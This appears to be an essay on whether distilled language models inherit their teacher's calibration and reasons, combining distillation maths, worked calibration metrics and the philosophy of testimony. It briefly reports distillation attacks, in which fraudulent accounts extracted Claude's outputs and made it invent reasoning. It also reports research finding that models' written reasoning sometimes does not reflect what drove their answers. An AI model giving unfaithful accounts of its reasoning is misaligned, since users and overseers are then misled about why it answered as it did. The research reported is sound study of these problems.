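# Does a distilled AI model inherit its teacher's calibration and grounds, or only its conclusions?

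## What can one model learn from another?

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mainly to move a large model's abilities into a smaller model that costs less to run. A well-distilled student gives many of the same answers as its teacher, often in similar words. It is less obvious whether the student is right as often as its wording suggests, or whether its answers rest on anything like the teacher's reasons.

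R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a student of this kind. The Chinese company DeepSeek made it by training Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, on reasoning written by DeepSeek's larger model R1. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave the student a question about ancient Athens whose right answer is Cleisthenes. They stopped its reasoning at successive points and had it answer immediately. It answered Cleisthenes every time, but its confidence rose when it added that he had created the council of 500, fell when it brought up Pericles as an alternative, and rose again once it had ruled Pericles out.

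Suppose R1 and its student both reply "Cleisthenes, almost certain". We can't tell the two models apart from these replies. The student may have acquired the conclusion, here just the name. It may have acquired calibration, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. If "almost certain" stands for 95%, about 95% of the answers it marks that way should be correct. And it may have acquired grounds, the evidence or reasoning for the conclusion, here perhaps the council and the order in which the Athenian statesmen lived. Philosophers of testimony, who study how people learn from being told things, have long argued over whether a hearer can know something without the speaker's grounds for it.

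A student can learn its teacher's conclusions without its calibration or grounds. Suppose the teacher, R1, is nearly always right about Greek history and nearly always adds "almost certain". A student that copies the phrase along with the names in R1's answers will also attach it to its own wrong answers, which are more common, so the phrase will overstate the student's accuracy. Huang (2026), in *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, plots confidence against accuracy for a large teacher and a small student to illustrate that distillation does not necessarily transfer calibration.

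A student can also be well calibrated without reaching the right conclusion. Suppose it wrongly answers "Solon, 40%", but 40% of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. It is wrong about Solon but still estimates its own reliability fairly well. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is a mild real example. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, Yoon and colleagues found it slightly less accurate than the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model (49.1% against 51.7%), but its confidence was off by less (0.195 on average, against 0.297), though both errors are large.

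Grounds are harder to identify, because a model can write out reasons that had little to do with its answer. A student might argue soundly from the right facts about the council and the dates, then write the wrong name or a badly chosen percentage. It might also recite the right facts after the answer was already settled. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of mismatch in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, using a model trained to forecast news events. They removed a news article from the model's prompt and compared its output before and after. In 23% of the cases where the removal had a large effect on the forecast, the written reasoning did not change to match. That model was trained through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, so the figure does not measure how distillation affects a student's reasoning. Still, it is a good enough reason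 not to count a written argument as grounds without further tests.

### How the teacher reaches the student

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean gave distillation its modern form, building on Rich Caruana's earlier work on compressing many models into one. They trained the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every class, which they called soft targets. An image classifier given a picture of a BMW assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and these differences carry information about which classes resemble each other. On handwritten digits, their large network made 67 test errors and a small one made 146, but the small one made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected one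 parameter, the student's general bias against that class, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s only from the probability of "3" that the teacher assigned to other digits.

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the basic loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, for one position in the text:

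$$\ell = -\sum_a q(a)\,\log p(a) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Here q(a) is the teacher's probability for token a and p(a) is the student's. H(q), the entropy of the teacher's distribution, measures how spread out it is, and the student cannot change it. What remains is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of q(a) log(q(a)/p(a)) over all tokens, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Say the teacher gives 70% to Cleisthenes, 20% to Solon and 10% to Pericles, and treat each name as a single token. A student with the same three numbers has a loss of 0.80 (in natural logarithms), the lowest possible. A student with 98%, 1% and 1% has a loss of 1.40, although its first choice is the same. So the loss rewards agreement with the teacher's whole distribution, doubts included. It has no term for truth. If the right answer were Solon, both students would score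 exactly as before. (Hinton and colleagues did better by adding a second, lightly weighted loss for the true labels.)

Many newer methods use the reverse divergence, which swaps the two distributions. The forward version above penalises a student for giving too little probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher, while the reverse version penalises it for giving too much to outputs that are unlikely under the teacher. The difference matters when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. Song and Zheng give the example of a teacher whose probability has two separate peaks and a student that can form only one. Forward matching spreads the student's probability across both peaks, while reverse matching concentrates it on one of them, which makes the student look more certain than its teacher.

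Often the student's developer sees only the teacher's text. Training then raises the student's probability of writing the same answer as the teacher. If the teacher's sampled answer is Cleisthenes, a student that gives it 70% has a loss of 0.36 and one that gives it 98% has a loss of 0.02, so the overconfident student now does better on that example. Over many samples of the same question, the average loss again matches the formula, because Solon and Pericles appear in their proper shares. But standard practice is to sample only one answer per question, as Cui and Pei (2026) point out in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* They found that this narrows the spread of answers a student gives, though students trained separately still differ a good deal from one another.

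A student can also be trained on reasoning traces, the steps a teacher writes before its final answer, so that it learns to write the steps as well as the answer. DeepSeek trained its R1 students this way. But a trace in a training set may not be the reasoning that produced the teacher's answer. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes requests that asked Anthropic's model Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. Anthropic traced these requests to DeepSeek.

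In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and training uses the teacher's probabilities to correct it token by token. This is meant to give the student practice in recovering from its own mistakes, which it doesn't get when trained only on the teacher's finished text. An older result on learning from demonstrations suggests how much this can matter. An error rate of ε per step can, in the worst case, lead to a total error of order εT² over T steps, because each mistake takes the learner further from anything the expert demonstrated. In a common version of on-policy distillation, if the student has written "Pericles" and the teacher gives that name a lower probability than the student did, training makes the name less likely. If the teacher gives it a higher probability, training makes it more likely. However, Song and Zheng cite evidence from mathematics that a fixed teacher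 becomes less accurate as the student text it has to continue grows longer.

In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student, but the teacher usually gets privileged context, such as a worked solution or the error messages from running a program. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works. The student is given only the question and writes an answer ending in something like "Confidence: 0.85". The teacher, with the privileged context in its prompt, assigns its own probabilities to each token of that answer. Training then reduces the reverse divergence, from student to teacher, at every token. This includes the tokens of the confidence figure, so a student without the solution learns from the confidence of a teacher that has it.

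All this is now ordinary practice. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds distillation in the training of Google's Gemma 3, DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, among others. Nemotron has more than ten specialised teachers, and in many of these cases the teachers are no larger than the student. Part of the appeal is efficiency. Qwen3's developers report that on-policy distillation takes roughly a tenth of the computing time of reinforcement learning and gives better results. The coding model Composer 2.5 learns from a copy of itself that has a hint in its prompt. Companies also distil each other's models, with or without permission. According to LawAI, Elon Musk said in court that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", and Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges that three Chinese laboratories obtained from Claude through fraudulent accounts.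 Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output.

### Calibration measured on ten answers

Take ten answers from a student, seven right and three wrong, and change only the confidence that comes with them.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. One sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap in each group, and weights it by the group's share of the answers:

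$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

If a student gives 95% confidence for every answer and its accuracy is 0.70, all its answers fall into one confidence group and its ECE is 0.25. Its overconfidence gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is +0.25. Unlike ECE, the gap has a sign, which distinguishes too much confidence from too little.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. Each right answer at 95% adds 0.05², or 0.0025, to the total, and each wrong one adds 0.95², or 0.9025. Seven right answers and three wrong ones add up to 2.725, and dividing by ten gives a score of about 0.27.

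Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, which Sarfati and colleagues explain as a bet. Someone draws one right and one wrong answer at random and bets that the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting as half a win. If every answer has 95% confidence, every bet is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

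If the student now says 70% every time, it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, because it is right 70% of the time. But its AUROC is still 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help a user decide which three answers to check.

A more useful student assigns 90% confidence to five answers, all of them right, and 40% to the other five, of which two are right. Its confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.10 in the first group and by 0 in the second, so the ECE is 0.05. The seven right and three wrong answers form 21 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 15 pairs and ties in 6. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (15 + 3)/21, or 0.86. A student can also rank its answers perfectly and be badly overconfident, for example if it assigns 99% to its right answers and 95% to its wrong ones.

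| Confidence on the same ten answers | Overconfidence gap | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on all | +0.25 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 70% on all | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on five right; 40% on two right, three wrong | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.86 |
| 99% on seven right; 95% on three wrong | +0.28 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The student that always gives 70% has the lowest ECE of the four. The student that gives 90% and 40% has the best Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, and for most purposes that seems the better way to rank them. ECE also depends somewhat on how the predictions are grouped. With ten groups of equal width, 99% and 95% fall in the same group, and the last student's ECE drops to 0.28.

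Near-constant confidence is common. On Yoon and colleagues' trivia questions, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B put more than 80% of its answers in two confidence bands, centred on 85% and 95%. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure of discrimination that gives no credit for ties, so any student with constant confidence scores zero. One of their self-distilled models averaged 97% confidence on science questions but got 49% of them right.

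### Four places to read confidence

The worked example took the confidence figures as given, but researchers can get them from a real model in four ways. They can use the probability the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. They can ask the same question many times and count how often the sampled answers agree, which takes many times the compute. They can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's hidden states (the numbers inside the network as it runs) to predict whether the answer is right. Or they can ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a number. Users see the stated confidence. The other three methods estimate internal confidence, and agreement between stated and internal confidence is called faithful calibration. A faithfully calibrated model can still be confidently wrong, for example when 95 of 100 samples give the same mistaken name and the model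 states 95% confidence.

These readings can disagree widely. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. On the same questions, probes separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, while stated confidence is close to chance. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for internal signals of accuracy and stated confidence in three small open models. In one model, a single direction in the hidden states tracked how often it answered a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80. The direction that tracked its stated confidence was nearly perpendicular to the first, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (identical directions would have a similarity of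 1). This suggests the model contained the information needed to state better-calibrated confidence but made little use of it in its output.

Even a single measure of a model's confidence can change with the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five models constant and changed only the text before them. The mean token probability of the same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally asked for a guess and a probability. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, changing the text reversed which was better calibrated, token probability or stated confidence.

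Distillation methods differ in which of these measures of confidence they train directly. Matching the teacher's full probabilities trains the student's token probabilities. Training on the teacher's text teaches the student to write "almost certain" after particular kinds of answers, just as it learns when to use any other phrase. Neither method sets a target for the hidden states, so a student may reproduce its teacher's stated confidence exactly while a probe on the student's hidden states gives a quite different estimate of whether its answer is right.

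## Can a hearer gain knowledge without the speaker's grounds?

A child who learns at school that Cleisthenes created the council of 500 usually doesn't learn the evidence for it. Her teacher may not know the evidence either, and may have taken the fact from a textbook, whose author took it from historians, who took it from ancient writers. Philosophers call this learning from testimony, and they use "testimony" for almost any telling, from a witness's statement in court to a remark that there is milk in the fridge.

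On the textbook analysis, a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she has good reasons for believing it. Nearly everybody agrees that the child can know who created the council. Philosophers disagree about which good reasons, if any, she needs. They might be the historians' evidence, which the child has never seen, or her own reasons for trusting her teacher. Some think she needs neither, as long as what her teacher says is reliably true.

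### Two principles

The traditional view consists of two principles, which Graham and Bachman (2019) set out in *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*. The sufficiency principle is that if a speaker knows something and a hearer believes it on her word, the hearer comes to know it too, or is at least in a position to. This usually assumes that the hearer has no good reason to doubt it. The necessity principle is that a hearer cannot come to know something by believing a speaker who doesn't know it. Graham and Bachman compare this to a friend paying your bar tab, which she can do if she has money but not if she is as broke as you are.

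A common argument that the speaker must have knowledge for the hearer to gain it compares testimony with memory. Nobody can know something today by remembering it if they never knew it before. Defenders hold that, similarly, nobody can know something by hearing it from a person who doesn't know it.

### Speakers who know and hearers who don't

Fred Dretske devised a case to show that a speaker's knowledge isn't sufficient for the hearer's. George can always recognise a Medoc, a wine from the Bordeaux region, by its taste, and he never confuses it with a Chianti, which he can also recognise. But he has a vague idea that Tuscany is in southern Bordeaux, so he thinks Chianti is also a Bordeaux. He drinks a Medoc at a dinner party and tells a friend the next day that he had a Bordeaux. George knows this. Dretske argued that the friend doesn't come to know it, because George would have said the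 same after a Chianti, even though he can taste the difference. Miao and Ungar's small language models had a similar defect, in that they contained an internal signal of accuracy that their stated confidence hardly reflected.

In Jennifer Lackey's case Almost a Liar, Jill truthfully tells Phil that she saw an orca while boating. She is reliable at identifying whales, and Phil has good reasons to trust her. But Jill wants to promote a whale-watching business and would have reported an orca even if she hadn't seen one. For that reason, Lackey denies that Phil knows Jill saw an orca, even though his belief is true and Jill herself knows it.

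The hearer's surroundings can cause the same failure. Graham imagines a country whose military has ordered every reporter to say that the president has been assassinated, whether or not it happens. Only one reporter, Adler, would print the truth either way. The assassination succeeds, Adler sees it and reports it, and a passer-by happens to pick up his newspaper from a stand full of others. On Graham's account, the passer-by doesn't come to know that the president is dead, because he could easily have picked up another paper, which would have carried the story even if it were false.

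Philosophers have argued less about these cases than about the cases against necessity. Graham and Bachman don't find that surprising, since plenty can go wrong between a speaker and a hearer. But these cases matter for necessity too. If a hearer needs something more than the speaker's knowledge, such as a speaker who wouldn't have made the claim unless it were true, then perhaps the hearer needs only that, and the speaker doesn't have to know.

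### Teachers who don't believe what they teach

Lackey's best-known case against necessity is Creationist Teacher. Stella teaches fourth grade and believes in creation as a matter of faith. She recognises that the scientific evidence is overwhelmingly against her and thinks she has a duty to teach what it supports. So she consults reliable books, writes reliable notes and tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. Stella doesn't know this, because she doesn't believe it, but her pupils seem to know it once she has told them.

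Paul Faulkner and others reply that knowledge can pass through a speaker who lacks it. The biologists behind Stella's books know how humans evolved, and her pupils come to know it through her. On this view, the necessity principle needs only a small change, so that it requires someone earlier in the chain of testimony to know, but not necessarily the last speaker.

Graham (2006) agrees in *Can Testimony Generate Knowledge?* that Lackey's case fails, and offers his own, called Fossil. Mr Jones is another creationist who teaches evolution because his school requires it, and he understands the fossil record well. On a field trip he finds a fossil, correctly works out that it comes from a long-extinct creature, and tells the children that the creature lived on that spot millions of years ago. He doesn't believe this, partly because he doesn't think the earth is that old. Nobody else has examined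 the fossil, so if anybody is the first to know that the creature lived there, it is the children.

Tyler Burge, a leading defender of the traditional view, answers that the knowledge is spread along the chain. Palaeontologists know what such fossils show, and Mr Jones has found this one. Together they have everything the children's knowledge requires, though none of them has all of it. Burge notes that mathematical proofs and scientific explanations often depend on several people in this way.

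Carter and Nickel, in *On Testimony and Transmission*, worry that this answer is dogmatic. They point out that a scientific instrument can give its users knowledge by reporting its readings in ordinary language, and nobody feels obliged to say that the instrument knows anything. They ask why human speakers should be different. They also construct a stricter case. Three devout physicists detect a particle whose existence contradicts their religion. One of them writes the paper, the other two repeat the experiment and referee it, and Stella teaches the result to her physics class. The physicists have excellent evidence, but the pupils are the first to believe the result.

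These teachers and scientists don't believe what they assert, but they do have grounds for it. Stephen Wright therefore argues that justification can pass to the hearer even when knowledge can't. If a speaker has good reasons for a claim and asserts it because of them, those reasons can support the hearer's belief even if the speaker doesn't believe the claim.

Lackey's Consistent Liar case is harder to fit into this account. Bertha has a brain lesion that makes her lie about the wild animals she sees. A surgeon who can't repair it makes another lesion that causes her to misidentify the animals consistently. When Bertha sees a deer, she believes it is a horse and lies by saying that she saw a deer. Her belief is false and she intends to deceive, but her reports are nearly always right. Lackey concludes that her friend Henry can learn from them, and that what matters in testimony is the reliability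 of the speaker's statements. Graham puts the reliability one step later, in what the hearer takes the speaker to have said.

Henry simply believes Bertha, exactly as he would believe an honest witness with good eyesight. Some critics argue that he is using her as a sign, as one might use an animal's behaviour to predict the weather, and so isn't learning from testimony. But that would be true only if he had noticed how well her reports match the facts, which he hasn't.

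Zimmerman (2008), reviewing Lackey's book *Learning from Words*, accepts that pupils can learn from a teacher like Stella but doubts that her beliefs are irrelevant. He argues that many of the pupils might come to share her view if they found out why she rejects what she teaches. That suggests they had been relying on assumptions about her beliefs.

### Does the hearer need reasons to trust?

Reductionists, whose view goes back at least to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. On this view, we learn from others by perceiving, remembering and inferring. For example, if my friend says he has a puppy and he is usually right about such things, I can infer that he probably has one. The standard problem for reductionism is young children. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's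 *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* explains, a three-year-old hasn't been around long enough to check many of her parents' statements, so reductionism seems to imply that she can't learn from them. An adult who asks a stranger for directions in a new country faces a similar problem.

Non-reductionists, who follow Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe what people tell her unless she has a reason not to. On this view, a child can learn from her parents, but critics object that it permits gullibility. Lackey imagines that aliens drop a notebook, apparently in English, which seems to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The person who finds it has no evidence that the report is false, but she also has no idea whether these beings tell the truth, so it would be irrational for her to believe them.

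Several philosophers have looked for a middle way. Elizabeth Fricker has suggested that adults need positive reasons but young children don't. In *What Is Transmission?*, Greco (2015) suggests that a hearer can skip the usual work of finding out only in some exchanges. A three-year-old whose mother tells him there is milk in the fridge can take her word for it, but a customer can't take a used-car salesman's word that a car has never been in an accident, even if the salesman knows it hasn't.

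### Grounds that only other people hold

If trust is the default, a hearer can have a right to her belief without knowing any of the speaker's reasons. Burge (1993) defends this in *Content Preservation*. He starts from Descartes's remark that at the end of a long deduction, we may know that the last step is connected with the first even though we can't hold all the steps in view at once and only remember having gone through them. On Burge's account, memory preserves the earlier results without adding to their support. The conclusion still rests on the proof, and the thinker doesn't need a further premise about how good her memory is. Burge thinks a hearer can depend on a speaker in much the same way.

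*Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) reconstructs Burge's argument for trusting testimony by default. On this argument, an intelligible statement is a sign of a rational source, because only a being with beliefs, intentions and reasons can produce one. Rationality is in turn a sign of truth, because a rational being has mostly true beliefs and doesn't make claims about matters it isn't competent to judge. So an intelligible statement is a sign of truth unless there is reason for doubt.

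Lying is an obvious difficulty, since it is sometimes rational. Burge replies that one function of reason is to present the truth regardless of private interests. In his view, a liar compromises her own rationality, and a hearer may presume that a speaker isn't doing so. Graham objects that something can have a function without performing it reliably. For example, rabbits' mechanisms for detecting danger may give false alarms more often than not and still keep enough rabbits alive.

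On the inheritance view, a hearer who depends on someone else's reasons in some sense has them. If a mathematician proves a theorem and tells a friend, the friend's belief rests on the proof, even if the friend couldn't follow any of it. Nick Leonard objects with a case about two detectives. Dell has excellent evidence that Steph, acting alone, stole the curry from a restaurant, and Doris has excellent evidence that Seth, acting alone, stole it. Each of them tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You seem justified in believing this. But if you had inherited their evidence, you would have evidence against both Steph and Seth, which taken together doesn't support the claim that there was only one thief.

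In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), Hardwig argues that a layman can rationally believe a claim if he has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for it, even if he could never carry out the expert's inquiry, judge its merits or understand how it supports the conclusion. The layman's reasons are evidence that the expert knows what she is talking about, but Hardwig denies that they are evidence for the claim itself. He points out that the case for the claim gets no stronger when the layman hears about the expert, and that a chain of appeals to authority must end with somebody who has evidence of another sort. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi keeps Hardwig's account of how experts depend on one another but rejects his view that the layman has no evidence for the claim, which Almassi thinks leads to paradox.

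Experts are often in the layman's position themselves. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then shared the analysis and measured 300,000 events to isolate the 47 that mattered. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig argues that either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it, or no individual knows the result and only the community does.

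### Is distillation testimony?

Stella's pupils understand her sentence, take it as a claim about the world and believe it, though they could have rejected it. A student model in training does nothing that clearly corresponds to this. The training program adjusts it to match the teacher model's output, and no step depends on whether the student finds that output credible. The procedure would run the same way on a false answer or nonsense.

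A hearer who is nearly sure that the answer is Solon has some reason to question a speaker who says Cleisthenes, but a student model that learns only from the teacher's text is corrected more strongly when it is nearly sure of Solon. If the teacher's answer is Cleisthenes, the size of the loss's derivative with respect to the student's score for that name is one minus the probability the student already assigns to it. The derivative's size is 0.02 for a student that gives Cleisthenes 98% and 0.99 for a student that gives Solon 99% and Cleisthenes 1%, so the example pushes the second student's score for Cleisthenes up about fifty times as strongly.

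Lackey's Compulsively Trusting is the closest of the philosophers' cases. Bill cannot distrust Sue. She tells him that she saw an orca, which she knows to be true, and he has no reason to doubt her. But he would have believed her just as readily if he had had massive evidence that she was unreliable or that no orcas live in the area. Lackey denies that Bill knows about the orca, and counts the case against sufficiency. Graham and Bachman point out that defenders of sufficiency can accept this verdict, because they never meant the principle to cover hearers who accept testimony irrationally. Both sides could therefore agree that a student trained in this way doesn't acquire knowledge just because its teacher has it.

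Unlike Bill's condition, the student's training ends. Afterwards its confidence may well respond to reasons, as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's did when it raised Pericles as an alternative and then ruled him out. Someone else can also do the doubting for the student. In a case by Sanford Goldberg, Frank pours away his leftover milk every morning but puts the empty carton back in the fridge for a few hours. His guest Mary sees the carton and tells her son that there is milk, which she doesn't know but which happens to be true today. Frank is in the kitchen and would have corrected her if the carton had been empty. Goldberg argues that because of Frank the boy can know there is milk. A developer who checks the teacher's answers against known solutions and removes the wrong ones before training does much the same for the student.

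Definitions of testimony don't settle whether training a student model on its teacher's text counts as testimony. Edward Hinchman's definition of telling requires the hearer to recognise that the speaker intends to give her a reason for belief. A training step doesn't depend on this recognition, but the definition also seems to exclude young children, who can't yet think about other people's intentions this way. Lackey's looser definition counts a message as testimony if a hearer reasonably takes it to convey information. The student processes the teacher's text during training and may represent what it means, but training updates the student's weights either way. It seems better to say that training is not testimony. The student's later answer to a user's question is much more like testimony, with the teacher further back in the chain.

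### Drill or memory?

If training isn't testimony, it might be closer to drill. A pupil who chants the multiplication tables until "fifty-six" follows "seven eights" hasn't taken anybody's word for it. Repetition has changed what she tends to say. Training works in much the same way, which explains why a student model can pick up "almost certain" as easily as a name. The comparison fits less well with what some student models can do afterwards. Hinton and colleagues' digit network recognised nearly all the 3s in its test although it had seen none in training, and drilling a pupil on the other digits wouldn't normally teach her to recognise a 3. Distilled language models also answer questions that weren't in their training data.

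Distillation can instead be compared to memory. Someone who proved a theorem but has forgotten the proof can still rely on the result, and on Burge's account her belief keeps the support that the proof gave it. Self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has the worked solution, seems similar. If the comparison held, the student's conclusions would keep the support that the solution gave them.

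But memory, as Burge describes it, preserves particular results, whereas training changes how a student responds to questions in general. A student facing a new question may have no earlier result to preserve. *Is Memory Preservation?* argues that even human memory does more than pass information along, because remembering draws on information from outside the original incident. Drill seems to be the better model of training. The comparison with memory is more useful as a warning, since a person can stay certain of a result long after forgetting the evidence that made her certainty reasonable.

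### Do language models know anything?

Both transmission principles depend on whether the speaker knows, and people disagree about whether a language model can. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 105 people on this question, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists.

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
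|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The rest were undecided or found the question unclear. Respondents were judging the models of 2024, which were much weaker than today's, so the first row may well be out of date. But the two groups also disagreed about what knowledge is. Of the computer scientists, 52% accepted a definition of knowledge as true belief, while 49% of the philosophers rejected it. Both groups were more favourable to a definition that requires knowledge to come from intellectual virtue, roughly from aiming at the truth and reaching it for that reason, with 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreeing.

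Whether an answer counts as knowledge can depend on the definition used. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, whether platypuses are mammals. It said yes, but it also said that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals don't. It therefore failed a strict version of the true-belief definition, which requires a model's beliefs to be consistent with one another. When asked to explain step by step, it listed the features that platypuses share with other mammals and noted that they lack some of the usual ones. Fierro and colleagues counted this as a justification, so the model did know under the definition of knowledge as justified true belief. This assumes that a written explanation can serve as grounds, which is doubtful if the explanation had little to do with the answer.

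If models know nothing, the original necessity principle implies that nobody can gain knowledge by taking a model's word for something. One way to avoid this conclusion is to trace the hearer's knowledge past the model to the people who wrote its training text. This is the same reply as in Creationist Teacher, with the model in Stella's place.

### What the theories imply about a student

Suppose a user asks R1's student who created the council of 500, and it replies "Cleisthenes, almost certain". The theories set different conditions for the user to gain knowledge from this reply.

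| Theory | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Necessity, in its original form | The student knows the answer |
| Knowledge can skip a link | R1, or somebody whose writing it learned from, knows the answer |
| Dispersed knowledge (Burge) | The sources in the chain have enough support for the answer between them |
| Inheritance | The student has evidence for the answer that can pass to the user |
| Reliable statements (Lackey) | The student would not easily have said this if it were false |
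| Reductionism | The user has independent reasons to think the student reliable |
| Non-reductionism | The user has no reason to doubt the reply |
| Vicarious knowledge (Hardwig) | The user has good reason to believe that somebody in the chain has the evidence |

The last three conditions mostly concern the user, and each is awkward to apply to a student model. A reductionist would want a track record, but a good record for R1 is only weak evidence about its student, and most users learn about either record from published test results, which are also testimony. Burge defends default trust by treating intelligible language as a sign of a rational source. A student trained to match its teacher's text could write intelligibly without being rational in his sense, so intelligibility is a weaker sign here than among people. Hardwig's layman can rely on the expert's evidence only if he has good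 reason to think that the student passes on what the expert found.

The theories about the chain and Lackey's theory disagree most clearly in two situations. In the first, historians know about Cleisthenes, R1 has learned it from their books, and the student repeats the sentence but would have said "almost certain" after any name. The chain contains the knowledge, but the student's statement fails Lackey's test. In the second, the student correctly answers a question that nobody in the chain has answered, as Mr Jones did with his fossil. Lackey needs to know only whether the student is reliable on such questions. Burge would have to find support for the answer scattered among the student's sources, and it is hard to see what would count as failing to find it when a model was trained on so much text.

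Lackey's condition is also the easiest to test. Researchers can compare a student's answers and stated confidence with the truth, without first deciding whether it believes anything. They need to test the student itself, not just R1, because a student that attaches "almost certain" to its answers whether or not they are true leaves the user in Phil's position, with a true report from a source that would have given the same report if it were false.

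## Does copying a teacher's probabilities or answers make a student calibrated?

Copying a calibrated teacher's probabilities can make a student calibrated, even if the student has much less knowledge than the teacher. Copying the teacher's answers can do the same, depending on how the developer picks them. Two natural choices, keeping only the teacher's most likely answer or keeping only its correct answers, tend to make the student overconfident.

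### The favourable case

Take questions whose answer is yes or no. For each question the teacher gives a probability q that the answer is yes. The student has less to go on. It may get a shorter prompt, or it may get the same prompt but be too small to draw all the teacher's distinctions. Either way, some questions that look different to the teacher look alike to the student, so the student has to give one probability, p, to the whole group. Its average loss over the group is

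$$L(p) = -\bar q \,\log p - (1-\bar q)\,\log(1-p)$$

where q̄ is the average of the teacher's probabilities in the group. The derivative of this loss is (p − q̄)/(p(1 − p)), which is zero when p = q̄. So the student does best by giving the average of the teacher's probabilities over the questions it can't tell apart. If the teacher's probabilities are right on average within the group, q̄ is also the share of those questions whose answer really is yes, and the student is calibrated. The same argument works for any number of possible answers, taking each in turn.

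The student's confidence in this case differs from the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a 99% probability on half the questions in a group and "no" a 99% probability on the other half. A student that can't tell the two halves apart learns to give "yes" a 50% probability on every question. That is the right confidence for such a student, although the teacher's is never close to 50%.

The condition on the teacher requires more than a good overall ECE. Suppose there are 100 history questions and 100 geography questions, and the student can tell only which subject a question is about. The teacher gives "yes" a probability of 80% on all the history questions and 50 of the geography questions, and 60% on the other 50. "Yes" is right for 70 of the history questions, all 50 geography questions marked 80%, and 30 of the 50 marked 60%. The teacher is perfectly calibrated overall, since "yes"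 is right for 120 of the 150 questions it marked 80% and 30 of the 50 it marked 60%. But the student learns 80% for history, where the true figure is 70%, and 70% for geography, where it is 80%. The teacher's errors on the two subjects cancelled out among its 80% answers, but the student's don't because it gives each subject a different probability.

### One example, several ways to teach it

Suppose two kinds of case are equally common. The chance of "yes" is 0.9 in the first kind and 0.6 in the second. The teacher can distinguish them and gives exactly these probabilities. The student can't, so it should give 0.75 for both.

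If the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, it learns the average of 0.9 and 0.6, which is 0.75.

If the student learns from the teacher's most likely answer, every training label is "yes", because "yes" is the more likely answer in both kinds of case. The student learns to give "yes" a probability of 1.0, because the label is the same whether the teacher's probability was 1.0 or 0.6.

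If the student learns from answers sampled at the teacher's probabilities, 90% of the answers for the first kind and 60% for the second are "yes". That is 75% overall, so the student again learns a probability of 0.75. The sample includes some answers that the teacher rated unlikely, and these keep the student's confidence down.

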